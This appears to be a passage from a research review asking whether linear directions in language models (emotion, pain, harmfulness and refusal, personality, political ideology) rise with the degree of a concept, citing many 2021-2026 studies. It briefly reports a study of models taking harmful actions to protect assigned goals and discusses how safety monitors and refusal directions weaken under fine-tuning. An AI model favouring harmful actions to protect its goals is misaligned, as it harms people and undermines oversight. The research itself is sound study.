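Hollowell reports how vector length varies across the 171 emotions but doesn't make this comparison. Length had a correlation of 0.15 with position on the arousal axis, which was not significant, and 0.41 with position on the valence axis. The shortest vectors included "troubled", "upset" and "distressed", and the longest included "hysterical" but also "playful" and "kind". These results do little to support length as a general measure of intensity, and Hollowell advises against reading it that way. But arousal is not the same as intensity, so length could still increase with intensity within a family of emotions such as fear.

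The stories would be a good test of whether projections rise with intensity. The word list includes several families of emotions that range from mild to strong, such as "uneasy", "worried", "afraid" and "terrified", or "annoyed", "angry" and "enraged", and every emotion has stories on the same 100 topics. A researcher could build a fear direction from half the topics, have people rate the intensity of the fear stories on the other half, and compare those ratings with the projections. Because every topic appears at every level, differences in topic could not explain a rise in the projections.

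### The pain axis

Pain comes in degrees, so it is an obvious concept for a graded test. In *The Pain Axis*, Tagliabue, Dung and Berg (2026) built pain directions in 25 open models with 2 billion to 72 billion parameters. Their main dataset has 200 sentences in ten categories. Five describe pain, including physical injury, grief and humiliation, and five are controls, such as fear, anger and harmless bodily sensations. Every sentence ends in "I feel:", and the direction is the difference between the mean activations for the pain sentences and the control sentences.

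On held-out sentences, a painful sentence had a 91% to 100% chance of scoring higher on the pain direction than a control, depending on the model. But the sentences were labeled by category and not graded by severity, so this result shows that the direction tracks the presence of pain without testing whether the score rises with its severity. The study also describes a "ladder" from vague discomfort to expressions of worthlessness, but its rungs are amounts of the pain direction that the researchers added to the activations, not levels of pain in the input.

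An intermediate projection need not mean an intermediate amount of pain. Tagliabue and colleagues also tested sentences about injuries in which the person feels no pain. These projected below the painful sentences but above the other controls. The direction seems to have picked up some signal for injury, and the model may not have fully processed the negation by the last token. Sentences about someone else's pain also projected less strongly than sentences about the speaker's own, so the projection depends partly on whose pain it is.

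Tagliabue and colleagues projected 420 short conversations onto the pain direction and standardised the results within each model. Conversations that involved gaslighting the model scored highest, at 0.85, and they list this category among those that models represent as most painful. Conversations with users who had a migraine, a broken arm or a kidney stone scored lowest, at −1.43, below casual chat, so the projection does not measure severity alone. They argue that the direction responds to harm aimed at the model. That would explain the order, but then differences between categories may reflect the target of the harm as much as its severity.

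Comparing examples within each category would avoid this problem. Each type of conversation has 20 examples, and people could judge, say, which rude critiques are the harshest. The projections already exist, so a within-category correlation would need only the new judgements.

### Could word associations produce these results?

Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, objects that a model could produce much of the evidence for emotion directions without understanding a situation. Banning the word "desperate" from a story doesn't remove the other words that go with desperation. One of Anthropic's stories describes a man who faces arrest and has lost his job and his wife, and words for these misfortunes often appear near "desperate" in ordinary text.

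To measure how much such associations can explain, Barenholtz replaced the language model's activations with averages of fixed word vectors, which ignore word order and context. The original stories were not available, so Barenholtz used 709 stories about 12 emotions that another replication had generated from the same prompt. On new topics, directions built from these averages scored a story with the matching emotion above one with a different emotion 84 to 88% of the time. Directions built from the emotion words alone did so 75 to 80% of the time. For the pain sentences, the figure was 85 to 88%, not far below that of the weakest of the 25 language models.

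Tagliabue and colleagues ran a similar check and found that word vectors separated pain from the controls nearly as well as the language models did, but they reply that word vectors fail to reproduce other properties of the pain direction. In the language models, conversations in which someone harms the model scored 1.03 standard deviations above conversations about a suffering user. With word vectors, the gap was between −0.44 and 0.30. The language models therefore represent more than the average of the words, but the extra information is about who is suffering, and this comparison doesn't show whether they also represent how much.

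Hollowell's results suggest that word associations explain valence better than arousal. Before the first layer, when each token still has the same vector in every context, the correlation with human ratings was 0.48 for valence and 0.18 for arousal. By the layer used for the main analysis, the correlations were 0.72 and 0.67. Arousal is closer to intensity than valence is, so this is some reason to think that the model computes intensity from context. But Plisiecki's directions, which used people's arousal ratings directly, reached a correlation of 0.58 using fixed word vectors, so a low correlation for one of the main axes doesn't mean that the word vectors contain little information about arousal.

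Barenholtz also ran a test similar to the within-class correlation, using historical figures instead of emotions. A probe on Llama-2-7B's activations explained 78% of the variation in year of death over a range of almost 2,800 years, but within a century the correlation between predicted and actual year was only 0.12. The probe's typical error was about 95 years, so it could hardly have ordered people within a century. Similarly, a projection that distinguishes fear, sadness and joy may be too imprecise to order mild, moderate and severe fear.

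Barenholtz accepts that the number templates are different. Their wording stays nearly constant, and the paper names them, along with steering, as the likeliest place to find evidence about the model itself. It is possible to say exactly what averaged word vectors could do with them. The Tylenol sentence has 11 words, ten of which never change, so

projection = (S + p(X)) / 11

where S is the sum of the projections of the ten constant words and p(X) is the projection of the number's own vector. In a sentence about something else, S and the number of words would be different, but p(X) would be the same. Fixed word vectors must therefore put a set of numbers in the same order in every template, whatever the numbers mean there.

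### Larger numbers or greater danger?

The reversed template suggested earlier, such as "A wildfire is {X} metres from my house", could therefore rule out both such word associations and a simple response to larger numbers. A third template, such as "The library owns {X} books", would show the effect of the number when there is no danger. If X ran from 500 to 8,000 in each template, the pattern of results for "afraid" would depend on which explanation is correct.

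| What the projection follows | Tylenol dose | Distance to wildfire | Library books |
|---|---|---|---|
| Danger | Rises | Falls | Flat |
| Size of the number | Rises | Rises | Rises |
| Both | Rises | Depends on which is stronger | Rises |

The published results don't settle whether emotion directions follow the seriousness of a situation. A larger dose and more hours without food are both more dangerous. Hong's totals pool all six templates, so they can't show whether the trend changes sign when a larger number means less danger. Results for each template would be much more informative, particularly if they showed where the strong trend in the wrong direction occurred.

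Body temperature would be a useful addition because both low and high values are dangerous. In "My temperature is {X} °C", the projection onto "afraid" should fall as X goes from 33 to 37 and rise as X goes from 37 to 41. If the projection only tracked the size of the number, it would rise over the whole range.

Even with a reversed template, the model could still rely on subtler associations. Texts that mention 8,000 mg of Tylenol probably also mention overdoses, and a language model could memorize that link without learning about quantity more generally. One way to check is to rearrange the same words. "I took 40 tablets over 2 days" and "I took 2 tablets over 40 days" have the same average word vector, so the model has to relate the two numbers to distinguish the dangerous case. Varying both numbers would give many levels of danger, mostly from combinations that are unlikely to be in the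 model's training data.

### Danger or fear?

A projection that rises with danger may not measure the speaker's fear. In the message about feeling great after 8,000 mg of Tylenol, the user isn't frightened, yet the projection onto "terrified" is higher than at the safe dose. Sofroniew and colleagues interpret this as the model's assessment of the situation rather than the speaker's feeling. That might help a monitor detect dangerous requests, but it would introduce error if a researcher wanted to measure the fear that a text expresses.

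The danger of a situation and the fear a person expresses about it usually rise together, but not always. A climber may describe a deadly route calmly, and someone with a phobia may panic about a harmless spider. A test could vary danger and expressed fear independently, at several levels each, and estimate how much each contributes to the projection. It should measure the projection both within the user's message and just before the reply, since the user's fear may matter more at the first position and the model's upcoming response more at the second.

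The rise in the "afraid" projection might also not be specific to fear. A dangerous dose is bad news, so the projections onto "sad", "guilty" or "upset" could rise as well. Sofroniew and colleagues already have 170 other emotion directions to compare. If the projections onto "afraid", "terrified" and "panicked" rose far more with the dose than those onto other negative emotions, that would be good evidence that the "afraid" projection follows something close to fear. A similar rise across most negative emotions would make the dose test mainly another test of sentiment.

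## Do harmfulness directions rise with severity?

There is little direct evidence that projections onto a harmfulness direction rise with severity. Researchers usually build and test these directions on requests labelled only harmful or harmless, and the projections also depend on how alarming a request sounds. The closest graded tests concern the morality of actions, and their results could come mostly from the difference between good and bad actions. But at least one model ranks harms very consistently when asked to compare them, so its activations may represent severity somewhere.

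### Harmfulness and refusal

A harmfulness direction is usually the average activation on harmful requests minus the average on harmless ones, taken at the last token of the request. A refusal direction concerns whether the model will refuse. Researchers build it from requests the model refuses and requests it answers, or from harmful and harmless requests at the last token of the chat template, the fixed text between the user's message and the reply.

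Harm and refusal directions are easy to confuse because chat models refuse most harmful requests. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) found a cosine similarity of only 0.16 between the harm direction in GPT-OSS-20B and a refusal direction from a later point in the text. The similarity was 0.98 on standardised activations at the end of the request, where the examples used to build the two directions overlap.

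Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable while Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, found that the effect of fine-tuning on harmfulness probes depends on the token position. They trained probes on eight chat models and applied them unchanged to 138 versions fine-tuned on harmless data. The fine-tuning weakened refusal in 84 of these versions. The probes still separated harmful from harmless requests about as well as before at the request's last token, but at the template's last token, the models with weakened refusal kept a median of only 38% of the original separation.

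One of their examples is a request for instructions on robbing a bank. On a scale where the average harmless request scores 0 and the average harmful one scores 1, its reading at the template's last token fell from 1.02 to 0.52 after the extra training. The request's severity had not changed, so the reading at that token can't measure severity alone. *Reactivating Alignment* (2026) nevertheless describes a jailbreak defence that uses the projection onto a refusal direction as a "harmfulness score". The defence's threshold is two standard deviations above the average for harmless prompts, so the score needs to separate harmful prompts from harmless ones but not rank the harmful ones by severity.

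### Severity, certainty and alarming words

Even at the end of the request, a high projection could reflect the severity of the outcome, the model's confidence that the request is harmful, or alarming wording. The requests below vary these three factors separately.

| Request | Worst outcome | Intent | Wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| How could I wreck my neighbour's flowerpot without being caught? | Minor | Clearly harmful | Plain |
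| How could I wreck my neighbour's car without being caught? | Serious | Clearly harmful | Plain |
| What might stop my neighbour's car from working? | Serious | Unclear | Plain |
| How do I kill the weeds strangling my roses? | None | Clearly harmless | Alarming |

If the projection follows severity, both questions about the car should score above the one about the flowerpot. If it follows certainty, the flowerpot question should score above the unclear question about the car. Certainty is a serious possibility because the log-odds derivation given earlier produces the same kind of direction from two classes without any measure of degree. If the projection follows alarming words, the question about weeds should score highest.

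Wording affects the harmfulness reading. In *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, Karne (2026) varied the bluntness of 647 harmful requests while keeping their intent fixed. Among the requests the model refused, the average reading rose from 3.1 to 4.9 standard deviations as the wording became blunter. Greater severity can't easily explain the rise, because the requests asked for the same things throughout. But blunt wording also makes intent clearer, so the rise could reflect certainty about intent as well as vocabulary.

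Some scales of harm combine severity with likelihood by design. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) rates a moderate harm "Low" if it is unlikely and "Moderate" if its likelihood is non-trivial. This makes sense for judging risk, but a projection that matched such labels could reflect likelihood alone. The same problem arises with Zou and colleagues' pairs, in which the riskier events scored higher. A test of severity needs a separate severity score like the one in *MME-Safety* (2026), which rates severity from 0 to 10 independently of how openly a request expresses the harm.

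### Graded tests of moral wrongness

In an early study, *Large Pre-trained Language Models Contain Human-like Biases*, Schramowski, Turan and colleagues (2021) built a "moral direction" in a version of BERT that represents whole sentences. They took the first principal component of the activations for questions such as "Should I lie?", with verbs chosen to be positive, neutral or negative. On 117 questions, the projections correlated at 0.78 with the answers of 29 students and at 0.79 with those of 234 people recruited online.

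But the participants answered only yes or no, and the human score was the balance between the two answers. The score therefore measures agreement, and nearly everyone agrees that both petty theft and murder are wrong. The online participants gave "stealing", "harming" and "killing" the same score, −0.7. The projections for these words were −0.6, −0.8 and −0.9, a plausible order of severity. But "eating meat" projected level with "stealing", and "harming animals" level with "killing people". Neither these few examples nor the human scores can show whether the direction ranks wrongs by severity.

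In *Value Entanglement*, Cho, Li and Leshinskaya (2026) computed a direction by subtracting the average activation on 48 sentences about harmful actions from the average on 48 about virtuous ones, so more harmful actions should have lower projections. Many of the sentences were extreme, such as one about setting off a nuclear device to cause a tsunami. They projected 464 moral scenarios from earlier research onto this direction, and the projections correlated significantly with people's ratings.

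They also wrote 17 sentences about actions that ranged from very immoral to very moral, each in four versions with different numbers of grammatical errors. About 41 people rated the morality of each version from −10 to 10 and agreed well (Krippendorff's alpha 0.82). In Qwen2.5-7B, the projections differed strongly between three levels of morality, while the number of errors had no significant effect on them. The published test statistic implies that moral level accounted for about 83% of the variation not explained by grammar.

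This is the best evidence that such a direction tracks more than a sentence's form, but it is weaker evidence that projections rise with severity. The statistical test compares the averages of three groups without regard to their spacing, so the result would be just as strong if all immoral actions projected to one value and the rest to another. The 68 sentences describe only 17 actions, or fewer than six per level on average. A much better test would be to correlate ratings with projections among only the immoral scenarios in the set of 464, which would show whether the direction distinguishes bad acts from terrible ones.

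Linear regression, a more flexible method, had only modest success with a related task. *Representational alignment yields generalizable safety in language models* (2026) used it to predict, from activations, ten numbers describing how people had categorised texts morally. In the best result for care and harm, the regression explained 34% of the variation in new texts (a correlation of about 0.58). A direction built from two extremes, without the graded labels, would probably do no better on that task. However, the ten numbers describe how people categorise a wrong, which is not the same as how severe they think it is.

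### LEGEND's safety margins

*LEGEND* (Feng, Qin and colleagues, 2025) uses distance along a safety direction to measure how much safer one answer is than another. The goal is to improve reward models, which score a chat model's answers during training. The data used to train reward models usually record which of two answers is safer but not by how much. *LEGEND* estimates this margin in four steps.

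1. A language model without safety training answers harmful questions, which gives the harmful responses. A template such as "I cannot answer that" gives the harmless ones.
2. The activation at the last token of each harmful response is subtracted from that of its harmless counterpart. The average difference, scaled to length one, is the safety direction v.
3. For a new pair of responses with activations h₁ (safer) and h₂ (less safe), the margin is (h₁ − h₂) · v, the difference between their projections.
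4. The margins go into ten bins with equal numbers of pairs, and each pair receives a value from 0.1 to 1.

The reward model then trains with the loss −log σ(r₁ − r₂ − m), where r₁ and r₂ are its scores for the safer and less safe responses and m is the margin. If the safer response scores one point higher, the loss is 0.31 with no margin and 0.69 with a margin of 1. A larger margin therefore trains the reward model to set the scores further apart.

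With these margins, reward models chose the harmless response about 2% more accurately, and the responses selected with these models had a win rate about 10% higher. LEGEND did about as well as margins averaged over several specially trained reward models, in about one-eleventh of the time. But these comparisons measure how useful the margins are in training. Two methods could assign different margins to most pairs and still produce equally good reward models. The human studies are in an extended version of the conference paper, so the paper's main results don't establish how closely the margins match people's judgements of how much safer one response is.

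LEGEND's direction may also run partly from answering to refusing, because the harmless examples are refusals. Two helpful answers could then differ in margin because one sounds more like a refusal. The bins also make any set of margins look graded. Suppose half the pairs had margins near 2 and the other half near 12. Bins holding equal numbers of pairs would still spread them evenly from 0.1 to 1, and most of the differences within each half would be noise. Comparing LEGEND with the same margins shuffled among the pairs would show how much of the improvement depends on ordering the pairs correctly. Correlating its raw margins with human labels such as "slightly better" and "significantly better" would test more directly whether the margins reflect the degree of difference.

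### A severity scale from a model's choices

Jaipersaud and Creager (2026), in *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals*, produced a convincing severity scale, but from the model's choices instead of its activations. They asked Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct which of two harmful actions was more severe and read the probabilities it gave to the two possible answers. They then fitted a Bradley–Terry model, which gives each harm a score v such that

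P(harm i is judged more severe than harm j) = σ(vᵢ − vⱼ)

If the scores differ by 2, for example, the model picks the first harm with a probability of 88%. The fitted order agreed with the model's preference in 98% of pairs and broadly followed the intended stakes, which ranged from short delays to 100 deaths. Combined with a similar scale for the importance of goals, the scores explained over half of the variation in how strongly the model favoured a harmful action that would protect its goal.

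The model must therefore compute something about severity when it compares harms. But that information may not lie along a direction built from harmful and harmless requests, and the model may not compute it at all when it only reads a request. An easy test would be to project each harm's description onto a harmfulness direction and correlate the projections with v.

Refusal may follow severity much less closely. Reblitz-Richardson gave OLMo-3-7B harmful requests at five levels of severity, and the model refused 0%, 17%, 0%, 17% and 17% of them, respectively. The test used a different model and measured behaviour rather than projections, but it is another reason not to use a refusal direction as a scale of severity.

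### Rising through the layers

Harmfulness projections can also rise from layer to layer, which has nothing to do with severity. In *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics*, Mohammad and Bayazıt (2026) built a separate direction at each layer, using difference of means with the covariance correction, and measured its cosine similarity with the activation at the prompt's last token. In Llama-3.1-8B, the similarity for harmful prompts was near zero for roughly the first eight layers, rose steadily through the middle layers and reached about 0.4 or more in the last layers. For harmless prompts, it stayed near zero.

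The horizontal axis of this curve is the layer, and every point comes from the same prompt, so severity is constant along the curve. Each layer has its own direction and activation space, and the training labels were only harmful and harmless. A rise from 0.1 to 0.4 may therefore mean that the two classes are easier to separate at the later layer, rather than that the model represents the prompt as more severe there.

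The curves also differ by type of harm. The curve for jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards, crossed a threshold at around layer 7, and the curve for prompts involving social stereotypes did so at around layer 19. This difference is in how early the harm becomes readable, so it doesn't show that stereotypes are less severe. To test the effect of severity, researchers would have to compare mild and severe prompts of the same type at the same layer.

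### False alarms and final tokens

If a harmfulness projection measured severity, a harmless request should score low however alarming it sounded. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, tested this with probes trained on XSTest, a set of prompts that uses the same alarming words in harmless and harmful requests, such as how to kill a Python process (a running program) and how to kill a person. On held-out XSTest prompts, the probes beat a classifier given only the text by 0.15 to 0.20 AUC, so their scores depended on more than individual words.

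On prompts from other sources, the advantage ranged from 0.03 to 0.20. The probes also flagged 29% to 42% of 1,319 prompts that sounded harmful but were benign. A boundary learned on one dataset was therefore unreliable on another, even though the training data had been designed to make alarming words uninformative. Raising the threshold enough to remove these errors would probably cause the probes to miss some harmful prompts, since it would work only if every harmful prompt scored higher than all the benign ones.

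Researchers usually read harmfulness at the last token of the request, which could create a less obvious problem. Suppose 80% of the harmful requests in a training set ended in a word rather than a punctuation mark, but only 20% of the harmless ones did. A detector that only checked whether a request ended in a word would be right 80% of the time.

A difference of means built from these requests would include the difference between ending in a word and ending in a full stop. Karny and colleagues found sensitivity to punctuation, which suggests that this is a real risk. The final token alone would produce a step, but its effect could also look like a graded response. If severe requests came from a dataset without final punctuation and milder ones from a mixture of datasets, the average projection would rise with severity even if the content of the requests had no effect.

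### The missing experiment

A direct test would keep the topic and wording fixed and change only the severity of the harm. For example, the prompt could be "How could I wreck my neighbour's {X} without being caught?", where X is a flowerpot, a bicycle, a car or a house. The intent is equally explicit in each version.

The object itself could still affect the projection, so each request needs a harmless partner, such as "How could I paint my neighbour's {X} without making a mess?" The quantity to examine is the difference

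D(X) = projection of the harmful request − projection of its harmless partner

If the direction represents only whether a request is harmful, D should be positive and about the same for all four objects. If it represents how severe the harm is, D should rise from the flowerpot to the house. If the projections of both requests rise but D doesn't change, that would suggest the objects' names are causing the rise.

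The test would need many templates covering different kinds of harm. Thirty would be enough to detect a gap of about three-quarters of a standard deviation between neighbouring levels, or a smaller one, because every template appears at every level. Some templates should have blunt and ambiguous versions, so that a regression can estimate the effects of severity, wording and certainty separately. The direction should come from requests not used in the test, with matched endings.

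Researchers should be able to get reliable severity ratings to test this. For *CAPSafe* (2026), a benchmark of physical hazards, two language models rated severity from 1 to 10 and their rankings correlated at 0.94. People agreed with the resulting order in 28 of 30 pairs drawn from different severity levels.

Researchers could run a rougher version of this test on existing data. *PKU-SafeRLHF* (2024) sorts harmful question-and-answer pairs into 19 categories and labels the harm as minor, moderate or severe. Minor harm is short-term and needs no outside help, while severe harm is widespread and requires a national or international response. Researchers could compare projections across the three levels within each category, controlling for length, vocabulary and the final token. This would at least show whether there is a rise worth testing with matched wording.

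## Do directions for personality and politics track degree?

Directions for personality and politics seem to track degree, but less precisely than the reported correlations suggest. Projections rise with the requested strength of most chatbot traits, and probes trained on voting records rank American lawmakers well from left to right. But much of each result could come from sorting the inputs into two or three groups. Researchers usually build trait directions from opposite extremes, but political probes can also learn from moderates, because every lawmaker has a position on a continuous scale.

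### Five levels of a chatbot trait

Karny and colleagues wanted to show users what personality the users' instructions would give a chatbot. They built directions for eight traits in Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small open chat model: empathy, sociality, encouragement, funniness, formality, toxicity, sycophancy (flattering the user) and hallucination (making things up). For each trait, Claude Haiku 3.5 wrote five pairs of system prompts (standing instructions to a chatbot). One prompt in each pair asked for the trait and the other for its opposite, such as compassion and cold detachment. Llama responded to 40 situations under each prompt, for a total of 400 responses per trait.

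GPT-4.1-mini rated how strongly each response showed the trait, from 0 to 100. The researchers kept responses to the positive prompts that scored above 50 and responses to the negative prompts that scored below 50, then computed the direction as the difference of means. They used the ratings only to select responses, so a response rated 55 counted as much as one rated 100.

For the graded test, Haiku wrote new three-sentence system prompts to express each trait at levels 1 to 5, with five prompts per level. The researchers projected the activation at each prompt's final token onto the trait direction and fitted a straight line to each trait's 25 projections.

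| Trait | Variation explained by level (R²) |
|---|---|
| Empathy, sociality, formality, funniness, toxicity | 0.73 to 0.90 |
| Sycophancy, encouragement | 0.56 to 0.57 |
| Hallucination | 0.34 |

A pure step would reach 0.75, as calculated earlier, so the lower values don't rule one out. Even 0.90 doesn't require five distinct levels. Suppose the projection is 0 at levels 1 and 2, 0.5 at level 3, and 1 at levels 4 and 5. The products of the deviations add up to 3, and the squared deviations add up to 10 for the levels and 1 for the projections, so

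R² = 3² / (10 × 1) = 0.90

This detector distinguishes only the opposite of the trait, a neutral middle and the trait itself, so it can't separate a fairly empathetic prompt from an extremely empathetic one. Scatter within the levels would pull its score below 0.90, so the best trait probably does better than this detector. But with 25 prompts, an R² of 0.90 has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.78 to 0.96.

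The design probably also inflates the fit. Karny and colleagues chose the layer using these same prompts, although using one layer for all eight traits limits the inflation. Haiku set the trait levels, and no human ratings confirmed them. Haiku also wrote both these prompts and the ones used to compute the directions, so the two sets may share stock phrases. Shorter prompts give larger scores, so length would explain part of the trend if Haiku described extreme traits more briefly than moderate ones.

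Karny and colleagues attribute the weak hallucination result to the behaviour's complexity. Hallucination lacks a clear opposite and is hard to produce on demand, so the responses used to compute the direction probably varied more. They add that the model may have refused more often for safety-relevant traits, which would leave fewer usable responses. Refusals alone probably don't explain the result, since toxicity is also safety-relevant and was among the five best traits. The problem may instead lie in the graded prompts, because it is unclear what hallucinating "at level 3" would mean. Using GPT-4.1-mini to rate how much Llama made up under each of the 25 prompts could have helped to settle this.

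In the same study, eighty people each wrote a system prompt for an emotional support chatbot and estimated, from 0 to 10, how strongly the chatbot would show each trait. Their estimates correlated with the projections for every trait the researchers could analyse, including empathy (0.68). The researchers did not use these prompts to choose the layer, which makes the correlations useful evidence.

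People's average estimate of a trait often differed from the average projection, and the researchers conclude from this that people misjudge their chatbots. That conclusion assumes that the projection gives the true amount of the trait. People expected their chatbots to be more humorous and less serious, more casual and less formal, and more honest and less sycophantic than the projections showed. The same pattern would appear if the zero point on each scale were in the wrong place.

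*Stable and Explainable Personality Trait Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) partly solves the problem of the zero point. It studies the Big Five, a standard set of personality traits that includes extraversion and agreeableness. Its directions also run between opposite extremes, but it computes the average activation under a neutral prompt too. This third point can show whether neutral lies halfway between the extremes, though not whether mild and strong versions of a trait fall in the right order.

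### Personality scores as training labels

In *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs*, Frising and Balcells (2025) used continuous scores instead of extremes. They had Llama 3.3 70B answer a 50-item Big Five questionnaire as each of 406 fictional characters, such as Tony Soprano, and explain each answer. The answers gave each character a score on every trait, and the explanations served as a description of the character. They then asked the model to respond in keeping with each description and recorded its activations. They averaged the activations of characters with the same score and fitted a linear regression to predict the score from these averages.

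The labels include many intermediate cases, but Frising and Balcells's main test only compares adjectives positively related to a trait with adjectives negatively related to it. The two groups separated cleanly when projected onto the trait's direction, but a direction built from two extremes could pass the same test.

The regression's fit to its own training data would also be weak evidence that the directions track degree. Each trait has ten items with five possible answers, so there are at most 41 totals. With so few averages, ordinary regression can fit almost any set of labels perfectly, as it did with Cacioli's 26 numbers. A better test would fit the directions on half the characters and rank the other half. Ideally it would use human ratings, because the current scores reflect how Llama portrays each character.

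### Probes trained on voting records

Politics offers a better source of continuous labels. Political scientists use the recorded votes of members of the US Congress to calculate a scale called DW-NOMINATE, which places lawmakers closer together the more often they vote the same way. Its main dimension runs from −1 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative). Elizabeth Warren is towards the liberal end, Rand Paul is towards the conservative end, and Susan Collins is nearer the middle. In slides for a conference talk, Kim and colleagues cite a finding that this dimension alone explains 83% of the variation in how members vote.

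*Linear Representations of Political Perspective Emerge in Large Language Models* (Kim, Evans and Schein, 2025) tested whether a linear probe could recover these scores from three chat models. The researchers asked each model for a statement by each of 552 politicians from the Congress of 2019 to 2021. The prompt ended with the start of the reply, "In 2019, [name] said that", and the researchers recorded the output of all 1,024 attention heads at that point. They trained a separate probe on each head by linear regression with a penalty on large weights. They fitted each probe on half the politicians and used it to predict the scores of the other half, then repeated this with the halves swapped.

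The table shows the probes' Spearman correlations with the true scores. The last column gives results for the same probes, without further training, on 400 news outlets. Panels of left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning analysts had rated the outlets' slant.

| Model | Lawmakers, best head | Lawmakers, average of 32 heads | News outlets, average of 32 heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0.854 | 0.870 | 0.798 |
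| Mistral-7B | 0.846 | 0.864 | 0.764 |
| Vicuna-7B | 0.861 | 0.885 | 0.720 |

When Kim and colleagues shuffled the scores among the politicians, the best head reached only about 0.15, so choosing the best of 1,024 heads can't explain the result. Nonlinear probes did about as well as linear ones.

The transfer to news outlets shows that the probes had learned more than a list of politicians' scores. Adding the direction to the activations also changed what the models wrote. The correlation between the amount added and the slant of the essays was 0.61 in Llama-2 and about 0.4 in the other two models. Neither result establishes a fine-grained order. A probe that only sorted outlets into left and right halves, with a random order inside each half, would average a correlation of 0.75.

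The test also differs from most others on degree because the prompt contains only a name and no political text, so the projection reflects what the model associates with that person. Kim and colleagues also applied the probes to essays on topics such as immigration and abortion to see whether the projection follows the content of a text. In their examples, the readings for each side's arguments mostly fell on the expected side, but Kim and colleagues left a systematic evaluation to later work.

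### Does the order hold within each party?

A high correlation across Congress may mostly reflect party membership. Suppose the two parties are equal in size, every Democrat has a more liberal score than every Republican, and the probe separates the parties perfectly. Three-quarters of the variance in the lawmakers' ranks then lies between the parties, which gives

overall correlation = 0.75 + 0.25 × average correlation within the parties

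A probe that separated the parties perfectly but ordered the members of each party at random would therefore reach a correlation of 0.75. The observed values of 0.864 to 0.885 imply an average within-party correlation of about 0.46 to 0.54, or somewhat higher if the probe put some lawmakers on the wrong side. This is moderate evidence that the probe tracks degree. But the estimate is indirect, and an average of 0.5 could come from a correlation of 0.8 in one party and 0.2 in the other.

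Another check by Kim and colleagues points to the importance of party. They cubed the scores, which keeps their order but shrinks the values near zero, and trained new probes. In Llama-2, the best new probe explained 61% of the variation, down from 82%. A probe that detected only party would show a similar drop, so the result may not mean that the model represents the original spacing of the scores. For example, if two Democrats scored −0.6 and −0.2 and two Republicans scored 0.2 and 0.6, party would explain 80% of the variation in their scores but only 54% of the variation in the cubes.

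Studies that ask a model for its judgement instead of reading its activations have directly measured how well it orders politicians within a party. *Large Language Models Can Be Used to Estimate the Latent Positions* (2023) had ChatGPT compare senators in pairs. The scores correlated with DW-NOMINATE at 0.967 overall, but at 0.838 among Democrats and 0.649 among Republicans. In *Measurement in the Age of LLMs* (2023), the correlation was 0.97 overall, but 0.83 in one party and 0.72 in the other. The paper attributes much of the overall correlation to the ease of separating the parties. *Graph-Augmented LLMs for Swiss MP Ideology Prediction* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.963 across the Swiss parliament, but its model captured differences among the Social Democrats less well than differences within other parties.

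Language models therefore have information about who is more extreme within a party. These studies used different models from the ones Kim and colleagues tested, and a model can use such information in an answer even if no single direction contains it. Kim and colleagues have published their data and code, so it would be simple to calculate the correlation between the probe's predictions and the vote scores within each party.

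### The European Parliament

Nourji (2026), in *Political Ideology in Large Language Models*, trained the same kind of probe on members of the European Parliament. The members' left–right scores were estimated from recorded votes by a method much like DW-NOMINATE. The data cover 695 members from 15 countries between 1999 and 2004. Nourji also asked the model to reverse the letters in American politicians' names, to test how much a name reveals without a political prompt.

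| Best head | Llama-2-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen-2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Congress, 2019–2021 | 0.854 | 0.881 | 0.833 |
| US names, letters to be reversed | 0.771 | 0.682 | 0.692 |
| European Parliament, 1999–2004 | 0.415 | 0.667 | 0.458 |

Probes for American Congresses from the same years reached correlations of 0.798 to 0.874, so the age of the European data doesn't explain its lower correlations. Nourji suggests that the models have seen less English text about European members, and that the European left–right scale may not match the American one. The European probes also generalised less well to members they weren't trained on.

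The letter-reversal test shows that much of the American result comes from the model recognising the person. The test's correlations are close to or below the 0.75 that party alone would give, so the model may mainly be using names to identify party, and the political prompt may bring out finer differences. Testing this would require correlations within each party, and Nourji lists analyses that control for party among the checks still needed.

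The heads that best predicted ideology in Congress also tended to be the best for the European Parliament, with rank correlations of 0.85 to 0.92 between the two lists. The models may still use different scales for the two, because each head's output has many dimensions and the two probes could use different directions within it. When Kim and colleagues applied their American probe directly to 411 parties outside the United States, its predictions had a correlation of only 0.531 overall with scores based on party manifestos. The correlation reached 0.92 in New Zealand but was negative in some countries, so the same projection can't measure left and right everywhere.

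### Continuous labels or two classes?

Training on continuous labels constrains where moderates project, but difference of means does not. In a regression, a moderate whose projection is the same as an extreme case's adds to the error, so the regression will produce a different direction if one fits better.

The strength of this constraint depends on the number of moderates. Few members of Congress vote near the middle, so a regression reduces its error mostly by separating the parties. Giving moderates more weight, or using equal numbers of lawmakers from each part of the scale, would increase their influence on the regression.

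A drawback of regression is that it can build a scale from cues that have no degrees themselves. Suppose a model stores only two yes/no facts about each lawmaker, their party and which party their state usually votes for, in two perpendicular directions. If Republican is coded as 1 and Democratic as −1, a probe with weights of 0.45 on the lawmaker's party and 0.15 on the state's gives four distinct levels.

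| Lawmaker | Party | State | 0.45 × party + 0.15 × state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Democrat from a Democratic state | −1 | −1 | −0.6 |
| Democrat from a Republican state | −1 | 1 | −0.3 |
| Republican from a Democratic state | 1 | −1 | 0.3 |
| Republican from a Republican state | 1 | 1 | 0.6 |

If lawmakers' votes followed this pattern, the probe would order them perfectly within each party, even though the model did not represent how liberal or conservative anyone was. Difference of means can also mix cues, since it includes anything that differs on average between the groups, but only a regression adjusts the cues' weights to match the scale.

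This possibility affects how we interpret transfer between tasks. In the thesis *Probing Political Ideology in Large Language Models* (2026), Zhang notes that DW-NOMINATE is strongly correlated with party. Zhang argues that if a probe trained on politicians' names also works on political statements and images, the model probably represents identity, party and ideological position along one shared dimension. But a probe that combined several separate cues could also transfer if the new task contained some of them. In an earlier conference paper (2025), Zhang leaned towards separate structures. Adding the direction to the activations strongly affected how models classified the bias of statements but had limited effects on simulated votes.

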